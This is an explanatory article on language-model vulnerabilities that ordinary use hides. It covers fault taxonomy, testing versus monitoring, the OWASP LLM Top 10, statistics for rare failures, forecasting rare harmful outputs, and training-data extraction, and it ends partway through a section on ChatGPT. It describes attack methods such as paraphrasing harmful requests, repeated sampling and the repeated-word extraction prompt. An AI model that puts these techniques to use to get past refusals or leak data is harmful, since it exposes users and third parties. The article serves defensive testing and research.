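# Language-model vulnerabilities that testing finds before release and ordinary use hides

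## Flaws, failures and the two ways of finding them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities computed from the text so far. Companies build such models into chat services, search tools, coding assistants and customer-support systems. Like other software, these systems have defects. Some become obvious within hours of release, when users complain about slow or garbled answers. Others go unnoticed through months of normal use, because no user happens to type an input that triggers them, or because nobody who receives a bad answer can tell that it is bad. An assistant may be able to reveal a stranger's telephone number, or one company's documents to another company's staff, without any change in the metrics its operators monitor.

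Developers and security researchers look for defects in two ways. They can test the system by choosing inputs to provoke a defect and comparing the result with what the system should do. Or they can watch it in operation and investigate whatever looks wrong. If ordinary use never provokes a defect, only a tester or an attacker will find it.

### The parts of an application

Development begins with pre-training. Engineers feed the network a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions of the next fragment. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns some passages word for word. Researchers call its ability to reproduce them memorisation.

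Next comes alignment training, in which the developer trains the base model further on sample conversations and human judgements of its answers until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The public normally uses this aligned model. Alignment training changes which answers the model tends to give but does not reliably erase what pre-training left in the weights.

A company can adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, often the company's own. It can also steer the model without any training through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the application places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Many applications add retrieval, in which software searches an index of the company's documents for the passages that best match a user's question and pastes them into the prompt. Applications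 can also give the model tools. The model writes a structured request, and the surrounding software carries it out, for instance by querying a database or sending an email.

Finally, one installation usually serves many customer organisations at once. These organisations, called tenants, may share the model, the hardware, the search index and the logs. The surrounding software has to keep tenants apart because nothing in the model's weights does so.

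Flaws can enter at each of these points. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of such a system into eight stages and lists typical weaknesses at each. Data collection brings in personal information and duplicated text, and pre-training can store rare strings in the weights. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Retrieval and memory can mix one user's material into another's session, and an operator may misconfigure the logs during deployment.

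An invented case shows how several of these can sit together in one product. A software vendor sells a support assistant to two corporate customers, an insurer and a parcel carrier. The vendor took an aligned model, fine-tuned it on past support tickets from both firms, and connected it to a search index that holds both firms' manuals, price lists and internal notes. Clients of each firm put questions to it through that firm's website. It answers well, and complaints are few. It also has three defects:

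- One ticket, in which a policyholder gives her name, her telephone number and the details of a claim, stood in the fine-tuning data several times because staff had reopened and copied it. The model has memorised it and can complete it from its opening words.
- The tickets show support staff who comply with almost every request, and training on them has worn away some of the model's refusals. To certain phrasings of the question it now explains how to get into another person's account, which the original aligned model declined to do.
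- The index returns whichever passages best match a question, without checking whether the person asking has the right to read them. The carrier's clients ask about parcels, and the best matches for parcels are the carrier's own documents, so no one has yet received the insurer's internal notes.

The memorised ticket is a realistic fault for this kind of product. Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova note in *A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models* that fine-tuning on smaller datasets improves a model at its task but can also lead it to memorise the data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that duplication and rarity both raise the risk.

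### Faults, failures and vulnerabilities

Engineers had terms for this situation long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, including what it is computing, storing and communicating, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

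In the support assistant, the missing rights check is a fault. Suppose a client of the carrier asks an unusual question about compensation, and the index returns a passage from the insurer's internal notes. Having that passage in the prompt is an error. If the model quotes it, the answer is a failure. But the model may ignore the passage and answer from the carrier's own terms. The error then never reaches the user, and nobody outside learns of it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure.

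The word "adjudged" matters when the faulty component is a neural network. No line of code contains the policyholder's ticket, because the ticket is spread across the weights. A tester who sees the model complete the ticket can still attribute the failure to memorisation and act on that judgement.

A dormant fault becomes active when the system receives a suitable input, which the taxonomy calls an activation pattern. How long the fault stays dormant depends on the fault and on how people use the system. Sometimes the condition is very narrow, as when a model behaves normally except in response to a trigger, which is a specific input or circumstance. An attacker may plant such a behaviour, or training may leave it in the model.

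Language models usually draw their output at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt may produce the ticket on one attempt and not on the next. The elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled response to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues called faults "elusive" when engineers cannot systematically reproduce their activation, and held that most faults left in large software after development are elusive. They had in mind faults activated by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Random sampling makes a fault elusive even when the tester holds both constant.

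Recognising the failure is a separate difficulty. Some failures are unsignalled, meaning that the system doesn't detect the departure from correct service and so gives no warning. Others are, in the taxonomy's words, "subjective and disputable". The specification never described the case, so people recognise these failures only by their consequences. Almost everything a language model writes is such a case, because no document gives the right answer to every question a client might ask. When the assistant gives the policyholder's telephone number to a stranger, the reply is fluent and polite, and the stranger may well take the number for the insurer's hotline.

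Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external one, such as an attack, to harm the system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also include weaknesses that people trigger by accident. The narrower sense, a fault that someone could use to cause harm, is more useful because "fault" already covers the accidents. All three defects in the assistant are vulnerabilities, whereas a bug that made it greet clients in the wrong language would usually be only a fault. A vulnerability can also result from a deliberate choice. The vendor may have left out the rights check on purpose, to get the index running sooner. Avižienis and colleagues include such choices, made for economy or convenience, in their taxonomy, and observe that the people who make them often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong.

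An exploit is one particular way of using a vulnerability. In 2004 the term meant a piece of attack software, but a sentence of plain English can be enough to exploit a language model. Blocking an exploit does not repair the vulnerability. If a website builds its database queries by pasting in whatever visitors type, an attacker can type a command that deletes a table. A filter that rejects the words of that command stops the exploit, but the next attacker can word it differently. Only changing how the site builds its queries removes the vulnerability. Similarly, researchers got ChatGPT to emit training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. A filter on repeated words would have stopped that prompt, but the memorised text would have remained in the model.

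Patching a flaw before removing it is often sensible. Avižienis and colleagues describe engineers repairing development faults in stages, first isolating the fault with a workaround and then removing it. Removing a fault from a language model may mean retraining the model, which is slow and expensive, so developers are often tempted to stop at the workaround.

### Testing and monitoring

In systematic testing, testers choose inputs, configurations and comparisons to provoke faults, and check each result against a stated expectation. They therefore observe responses to inputs that users may never send. In routine monitoring, operators watch a live system's logs, metrics, sampled conversations and user complaints. They observe responses to ordinary traffic, the distribution of inputs that real users send, and usually have no expected answer to compare with each response.

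An oracle is whatever tells a tester that an output is wrong. Each fault in the support assistant needs a different one. The tester needs the fine-tuning data to recognise the memorised ticket, and a list of who may read each document to recognise one that reached the wrong reader. The tester can recognise a lost refusal by putting the same request to the model as it was before fine-tuning. A tester can also create an oracle by planting a canary, a unique made-up string, in the insurer's documents. If the string appears in an answer to one of the carrier's clients, it proves that text from those documents leaked.

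Testers can work on a live system, so the release date does not separate the two methods. Avižienis and colleagues make a similar distinction within maintenance. Corrective maintenance removes reported faults that have already caused errors, while preventive maintenance aims to uncover faults before they cause errors in normal operation.

Not every test provokes hidden faults. To estimate reliability, engineers run what the taxonomy calls operational testing, with inputs as close to real use as possible. The support assistant would pass, because a thousand typical questions about parcels and policies would leave all three faults dormant, just as a thousand real clients did. Security requires the opposite kind of test, in which the tester verifies that the system cannot do more than its specification allows.

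How much such a test reveals about the live product depends on how testers run it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes security guidance, sets out a procedure in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*. Testers pair each attack input with a method of detecting success. They use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the production system, and they run each test several times because outputs vary. For systems that act through tools, the guide calls for reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also treats an untested document source as a finding, which is stricter than common practice but correct given how dormant faults behave.

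Several activities are loosely called testing. Red teaming is an open-ended search in which people or programs play the attacker. The red-teaming guide that OWASP (2025) announced covers both weaknesses in the model itself and mistakes in how developers integrate it with other systems, along with the range between them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes models comparable but omits whatever its makers did not think to ask. An audit compares a system and its operator's records with stated requirements, and an auditor may discover the missing rights check by reading a settings file, without prompting the model. In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small group of users and expands the group as confidence grows. This amounts to monitoring on a smaller scale, since the inputs still come from users.

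### Which flaws belong to language models

A language model has all the usual flaws of networked software, as well as some of its own. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include flaws "specific to, amplified by, or operationally transformed by LLMs". They count a general software flaw only if the model changes the path of an attack or its impact. SQL injection, the database attack described above, is decades old, but it qualifies when a model writes the database query from a user's sentence.

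Suppose an operator leaves the database of users' conversations open to the internet. This is a configuration fault that any conventional scan can find, and it would be the same fault if the database held orders for shoes. It seems to belong under OWASP's separate heading for application threats that are not specific to AI. The impact is arguably different, because people may tell a chatbot things they would not type into an order form, and the survey's table of weaknesses does include exposed endpoints and misconfigured logging. But if impact were the criterion, nearly every fault near a model would count as a language-model vulnerability. The path of the attack is a better criterion, and by that measure the open database is an ordinary flaw in a system that happens to contain a language model. Ordinary use still doesn't reveal it, because the chat works normally while the database is open.

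A retrieval index without permissions is harder to classify. Company search engines had the same defect before language models existed, but a person using one sees a list of files, whose titles may reveal the mistake, and has to open a file to read it. A model reads the passage and works it into an answer, perhaps without naming the source, so the user can receive the information without knowing that the document exists. The fault is therefore conventional, though it can cause harm in a new way. The test should target the index itself. OWASP AI Exchange advises querying it directly with different users' credentials, without involving the model. An index that returns forbidden passages fails even if the model then leaves them out of its answer. The guide adds that many retrieval failures are of this kind and that red teams who only write prompts will miss them.

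When a model recites a customer's record, the fault depends on where the record came from. If the model memorised it in training, the fault is in the weights, and conventional programs have no exact equivalent. If the index supplied it, this is the permissions fault again. If the customer typed it in a minute earlier, there may be no fault at all. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* also separates leaks of training data from leaks of what the model received during a user's session. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation does not protect against over-permissive retrieval. A tester can often tell these two faults apart by switching retrieval off and asking again in a fresh session. Because the same output can have quite different causes, the definition works for faults but not for failures.

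Practitioners mostly leave such questions aside and work from a list. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the ranking in the current 2026 edition:

1. Prompt injection, in which the system treats text from an attacker as instructions
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, or too much power to act unsupervised
4. Supply chain
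5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources and money
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, which includes leaks of the system prompt
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the numerical indexes behind retrieval
10. Improper output handling

Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM Top 10 were based only on practitioners' votes. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), votes now count for 75% of the ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents counts for the rest. Prompt injection still ranks first, although few of the recorded incidents involve it. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to block it. That may be right, but incident records can include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they would undercount hidden faults even if there were no defenses.

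The list sorts risks by type, and some of the support assistant's faults fit its categories better than others. The memorised ticket comes under sensitive information disclosure. The missing rights check could go there too, or under vector and embedding weaknesses. The lost refusals are harder to place. The 2026 edition puts the subversion of a model through fine-tuning under data and model poisoning, but the vendor trained the model on its own genuine tickets, without poisoning anything.

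## Why ordinary use leaves a flaw unseen

A fault can go unnoticed through a thousand ordinary conversations, as the support assistant's did, for any of four reasons. Its trigger may be rare. If it does cause a failure, people may have no way to check whether the answer is correct, a single answer may not show the failure, or the logs may omit the evidence.

### Four ways to stay hidden

Ordinary traffic may rarely contain the trigger. Clients asking about parcels, for instance, do not type the opening words of the policyholder's ticket. A trigger can also look innocent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school arithmetic problems made from templates that varied the names and numbers but kept the reasoning the same. Each template produced about 100,000 variants. Mistakes were rare on many templates, but they clustered. In a problem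 about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For each of the other two models, a single value in one template accounted for more than 80% of the failures. A tester would think the model nearly perfect if the test problems never included 2/7, though a pupil with many sevenths in their homework might see it fail repeatedly.

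In other cases, people see the faulty output but cannot tell that it is wrong. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that the lawyer's review could not catch them, because an invented case name looks just like a real one. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and nothing in the system checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's actual policies. Anyone with the right document could have recognised either failure at once. Such failures can last a long time, as one did in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which did not use a language model. Auditors accepted its figures as correct, and more than 700 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

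Some failures do not appear in any single answer. Suppose two policyholders describe the same burst pipe in the same words, and the support assistant encourages one to claim and discourages the other because their names differ. Each reply seems sensible on its own, so only a tester who sends both versions and compares the replies will find the fault. The same is true of some leaks between tenants, where one tenant's activity changes another's answers. A comparison with a specification can also expose a fault. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models by reinforcement learning. One line of code used an average over the whole answer instead of a separate value for each fragment. The error measure that engineers watch during training kept falling as usual despite the bug. A contributor found it by comparing the code with the specification of the DeepSeek-V3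 model.

Finally, the evidence may exist without anyone recording it. Suppose the vendor logs each question and final answer but not the passages that the index returned. If the assistant paraphrases the insurer's notes in an answer to one of the carrier's clients, the log will contain a plausible sentence about compensation but no source, and an investigator could not tell whether the assistant leaked the notes or guessed. Bajaj calls this blindness incidental, because the operator could have measured the missing signal. It is structural when none of the available signals would reveal the failure. Bajaj also cites a study by Pandey in which the diversity of a system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5 over five evaluation periods while its accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

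Of 36 incidents that Bajaj could verify from public sources, 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks to months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is one researcher's classification of a small collection. The collection also cannot include incidents that nobody discovered, so it gives no reliable estimate of the share of all failures that are silent.

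### The chance of noticing

A short formula combines triggering and recognition. Let p be the chance that one conversation triggers the failure, and r the chance that somebody recognises the failure once it has happened. One conversation then produces a noticed failure with probability p·r and fails to do so with probability 1 − p·r. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them pass without a noticed failure is (1 − p·r)^n. The chance of noticing at least one is therefore

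1 − (1 − p·r)^n.

Suppose a fault appears in 1 conversation in 100,000, and users or reviewers recognise 1% of the failures. A million conversations will contain about 10 failures, but the chance that anyone notices even one is 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

Suppose a tester suspects where the flaw is, prompts aimed at it trigger the failure 5% of the time, and the tester has an oracle that detects every failure. The chance of finding the flaw in 100 trials is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The table gives the chance under other assumptions.

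| Method | Chance of triggering (p) | Chance of recognition (r) | Trials (n) | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 million | 9.5% |
| Monitoring with ten times the traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 million | 63% |
| Monitoring with better recognition | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 million | 63% |
| Monitoring with no oracle | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | Any number | 0 |
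| Test aimed at the weak spot | 5% | 100% | 100 | 99.4% |

Because p and r enter only as a product, a tenfold increase in recognition helps as much as a tenfold increase in traffic, and more traffic does not help at all if recognition is impossible. Operators can often improve recognition more easily than they can increase traffic, for example by planting canary strings in documents and searching every answer for them.

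The comparison is too favourable to the tester in one respect, because it assumes that the tester chose the right kind of prompt. If the fault lies elsewhere, p is zero for those prompts and the hundred trials will not find it. A tester with ten equally plausible suspicions would need about a thousand trials to check them all, still far fewer than 30 million. The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same prompt a hundred times measures how often that prompt fails, but gives little information about similar prompts.

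### What a clean record proves

Monitoring and testing often produce no failures, and operators then have to decide what that result means. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a formula that assumes every failure is recognisable. If each input fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

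By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. The rule comes from setting the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, to 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) ≈ −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three thousand clean trials put the limit at 1 in 1,000. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000, the rate in the example above, would take 300,000 clean trials.

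The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate but never shows that the rate is zero. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the trials, so a clean record on typical questions doesn't limit the failure rate on hostile ones. It bounds the average failure rate, so the model could still fail every time on a particular input. It also counts only failures that the oracle can recognise. If the oracle recognises a fraction r of failures, the rule bounds p·r, and the limit on the failure rate p is 3/(n·r). For an operator who hears of no failure in a million conversations and recognises 1% of failures, the limit is about 1 in 3,300, which allows for about 300 failures in those conversations.

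Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior information about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so after a year without failure, the chance of another such year is one half.

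The same expression, applied to conversations instead of hours, suggests that small evaluations provide weak evidence. After 1,000 clean test conversations, the chance that the next million will also be clean is about 0.1%. This estimate is low largely because it assumes complete ignorance before testing, and a developer with sound evidence from similar systems may reasonably be more confident. But Littlewood and Strigini show that such evidence would have to be strong. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing has to believe almost as much before the test begins.

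Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software directly. If the permitted chance of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 states that such levels of reliability are very difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing.

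Few people ask a chatbot to meet an aviation standard, and developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli found that direct testing becomes feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run quickly. However, they warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. This problem is acute for language models, since a person may need an hour to check what the model wrote in seconds. Even with automatic checking, measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below some limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million answers.

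### Faults that surface once in thousands of years

Data from older software suggest that faults this rare are common. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time on one machine. The data apparently come from E. N. Adams's *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), published in IBM's research journal. If 5,000 customers run the program all year, each of these faults will surface about once a year among them, but any one customer will probably never see it.

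Littlewood and Strigini explain why such faults accumulate. A program begins with many faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. Engineers tend to find and repair the frequent ones first, so rare faults make up a growing proportion of those that remain. Each takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In the testing of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli report a similar pattern in another program, whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 11% and then to 0.26% over its first three versions, but only to 0.08% over the next three.

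We should therefore expect a long quiet period after release even if many faults remain, because early failures have already led to the removal of the faults that ordinary use finds easily. Failures may also resume without any change to the program. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, tracked the faults that surfaced in a large operating-system product during its first two years in customers' hands and showed that the mix of triggers changed over time.

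Developers seldom remove faults from language models one by one, as they do with these programs. A new round of training can suppress a thousand bad answers at once and may create others. The selection effect still applies to the faults developers fix, since those are the ones users and testers report.

### Forecasting from near misses

When a model hasn't failed, counting failures discards information about how likely it was to fail. Suppose a model refuses two harmful requests. It might give a harmful answer to one of them once in 50 attempts and to the other once in a billion, but a log would record the same refusal for both. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference and use it to predict failures in a much larger set of queries than they tested.

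1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query. The direct way is to sample many answers to the query and count how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the tester can instead compute its probability from the model's own output probabilities.
2. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, so it preserves the ranking, but it spreads the extreme values in a way that makes the next step possible.
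3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note what fraction of the test queries score at least as high, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that fraction.
4. Extend the line to a smaller fraction, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the fraction of scores above a given value falls approximately in a straight line as that value rises.

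This invented example uses two points instead of the ten. A tester tries 1,000 prompts. The top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 reach 3.6%. The corresponding scores are −1.51 and −1.20, so the score rises by about 0.305 each time the fraction shrinks tenfold. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 takes two more steps, which raises the score to about −0.59. That score converts to an elicitation probability of about 16%, so the tester should expect one prompt among 100,000 of the same kind to succeed about that often. The worst of the 1,000 test prompts would usually produce a refusal, so a tester who tried it once would probably record a pass.

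Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on their base models. The test queries asked for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and a model generated 100,000 of them for each substance. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% counts as a success if the true value is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but such a forecast is still more informative than a report that all 900 queries passed. Across all the sizes they tried, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

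In most of these experiments, "failure" meant producing one particular harmful sentence, because its probability is easy to compute. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time. The forecasts were also good for non-hostile inputs, when the researchers varied the system prompt and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown.

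The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. They also note that a line fitted to the ten highest scores depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. Their largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, while a popular service may handle billions of queries. More fundamentally, the method needs test queries that come close to triggering the misbehavior. If a model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears, every query without the phrase may have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and the fitted line will not indicate that the phrase exists.

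### Estimating rare failures in 2026

More recently, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure small probabilities with fewer samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first asked five small open models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly, without trying to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

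These figures depend on another model that judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 attempts at each question, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to about 63% of the questions that the model always handled safely. The low result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the 74% could still include some false alarms.

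To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made a hundred times more likely counts as a hundredth of an answer. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 are enough for a rate near 1 in 10,000. This addresses a weakness in the work of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to use the probability of one fixed sentence as a proxy. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

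Kim and colleagues apply the same principle to inputs. Their program learns which values in an arithmetic problem tend to cause mistakes, samples those values more often, and then corrects for the bias this introduces. In the best case, this cut the number of answers needed by a factor of 156. It also distinguished between models with similar ordinary scores. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

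*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing commercial models that needs only prompts and responses. The researchers use a separate open model to define a random distribution of prompts, then measure how severe each response is, for instance by its length. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, an event reached after four rounds has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the tester finds it without waiting for it to occur by chance. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long output.

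Eshra and colleagues state that those estimates are not rates for real users, because nobody's traffic resembles their artificial prompts. They chose these prompts to compare models under identical conditions. They note that OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which use more realistic conversations, lose precision once a behaviour becomes rare enough.

All of this work makes rare triggers easier to find or measure, but it requires an oracle that a computer can apply easily: a correct numerical answer, a count of words, or a judging model. It would be of little help in finding an invented court case or a paraphrased internal note unless the tester first found a way to recognise one.

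### Too rare to matter?

Some flaws too rare for anyone to notice are also too rare to do harm. If the support assistant greets one client in 100,000 in the wrong language, ten clients in a million will be briefly puzzled, and retraining the model would cost more than it is worth. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Jones and colleagues concede that a determined search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice.

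But a common failure may also go unseen. If nobody can tell whether the answers are correct, the assistant could give out wrong advice every day, and the complaints would look the same as if the advice were correct. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures on a large service. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which produces one harmful answer a day on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm, and leaking one customer's medical claim every day would not be tolerable.

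The objection fails most clearly against an attacker. The failure rate in ordinary traffic is an average over millions of people who aren't trying to make the model fail, whereas an attacker can choose the most promising prompt and repeat it. If that prompt succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Rewording the prompt can save most of that effort. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful question, without asking it to make them more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would answer the original wording harmfully about once in a million attempts and the most effective paraphrase 19% of the time. An attacker who did not know which paraphrase was best could try each one 20 times, for a total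 of 500 attempts. The 20 attempts with the best paraphrase would alone give a better than 98% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Attackers also tend to have the oracle that the operator lacks. Someone who wants instructions for breaking into an account can try them out, and a competitor who wants the insurer's price list will recognise it. In the formula, an attacker raises both p and r, which had been small enough to hide the fault from the operator.

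Operators can limit the number of attempts from one account, and hundreds of variations on the same harmful request are easy to spot in a log. Monitoring works well against this sort of attack because the attempts are unusual, even if the model refuses every one. It works less well when the prompts look innocent. A stranger who asks the support assistant about the insurer's compensation rules may need only a few polite questions to reach the internal notes. The failure rate in ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to the importance of a fault that can do harm only by accident, but to judge a vulnerability, the operator needs to know how often the failure occurs when someone is trying to cause it.

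## Training data that comes out in responses

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the text in its training data more probable. Grammar and common facts help the model predict millions of passages, but the digits of the policyholder's telephone number help it predict only one ticket. Those digits can't be derived from a general rule, so the model can make them more probable only by storing them in some form.

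Even a small model can reproduce text that appears only once in its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 weights on the result. The network was too small to memorize the whole dataset, but when the researchers typed the sentence and the first few digits of the number, it supplied the rest.

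Memorisation increases with the number of copies of a passage, the number of passes over the data and the size of the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of several models. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes in one step, about three quarters of a word on average. The 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA copied 0.29% of its output from known web text, in runs of at least 50 tokens, and the 65-billion-weight version copied 0.79%. The researchers estimate that GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion weights, uses about a tenth of its capacity for passages it can reproduce. Removing duplicate documents before training reduced the amount of memorised text only slightly, which they attribute to the coarse method of removal.

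### Two definitions of memorisation

A model has discoverably memorised a passage if it produces the passage when given the text that comes before it in the training data. It has extractably memorised a passage if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. The vendor of the support assistant can test for discoverable memorisation by giving the model the opening of each ticket. If a stranger obtains a ticket by trying different prompts, that ticket is extractably memorised.

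*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly. This is a strict requirement. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, random sampling produces all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, and at 99% per token it does so about 60% of the time.

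Many tests take the most likely token at each step instead of sampling randomly, and record only whether the model reproduces the passage. Some newer tests compute the passage's elicitation probability, which is the probability of sampling the correct continuation, as *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) notes. A passage that the model doesn't reproduce in the first kind of test may still come out after repeated sampling. The same paper extends extraction to diffusion language models, which can fill a gap in the middle of a passage as well as continue it.

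Before 2023, language models seemed to have memorised far more text than an attacker could extract without access to the training data. Given the openings of real training passages, many models could complete about 1% of their training data. But researchers who attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without its training data had confirmed only about 600 memorised passages, because they had to look up each candidate by hand in a search engine. Nasr and colleagues repeated that attack on open models whose training data anyone can download, automated the lookup, and found millions of memorised passages. The earlier attack had worked far better than anyone knew, mostly because researchers had no practical way to check all its output against the training data.

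Each test misses some memorized passages. In one sample of passages from GPT-Neo's training data, the model completed 5,010 when given their true openings. Prompts made from random Wikipedia snippets extracted 1,799 of these, plus 618 that the true openings had missed.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an aligned model behind ChatGPT. They first gave it random snippets of text and asked it to continue them. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, only 0.02% belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with at least 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model that follows instructions but does not hold conversations. The researchers wrote that ChatGPT appeared 50 times more private than any prior model. That overstates the difference, since OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, copied only 0.031%. Still, compared with models of similar ability, alignment seemed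 to have solved the problem.

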